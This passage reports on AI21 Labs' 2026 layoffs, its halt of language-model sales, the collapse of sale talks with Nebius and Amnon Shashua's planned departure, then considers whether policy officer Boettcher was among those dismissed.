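On 18 May 2026, Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* reported that the company was dismissing 110 of its 180 staff and would stop selling language models. It kept mainly researchers and product developers, to work on Maestro, a system for managing AI agents. Ynet's *Amnon Shashua's AI firm cuts over 60% of staff after sale talks collapse* reported that talks about a sale to the cloud company Nebius had collapsed. In July, Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* reported that Shashua planned to leave the company and its board. Shoham and Goshen were still there in November, when Asaf Gilad (2026) interviewed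 them for the Hebrew edition of Globes about the crisis and a new product.

It is not publicly known whether Boettcher was among those who lost their jobs. He was hired as a policy officer to help companies use AI21's language models. The company no longer sells them and kept few people outside research and product development, so he would have been an obvious candidate. But businesses that use Maestro also need rules for their AI agents, which would have been a reason to keep him. His research fellowship at AI and Faith is the only affiliation for which there is evidence from 2026.
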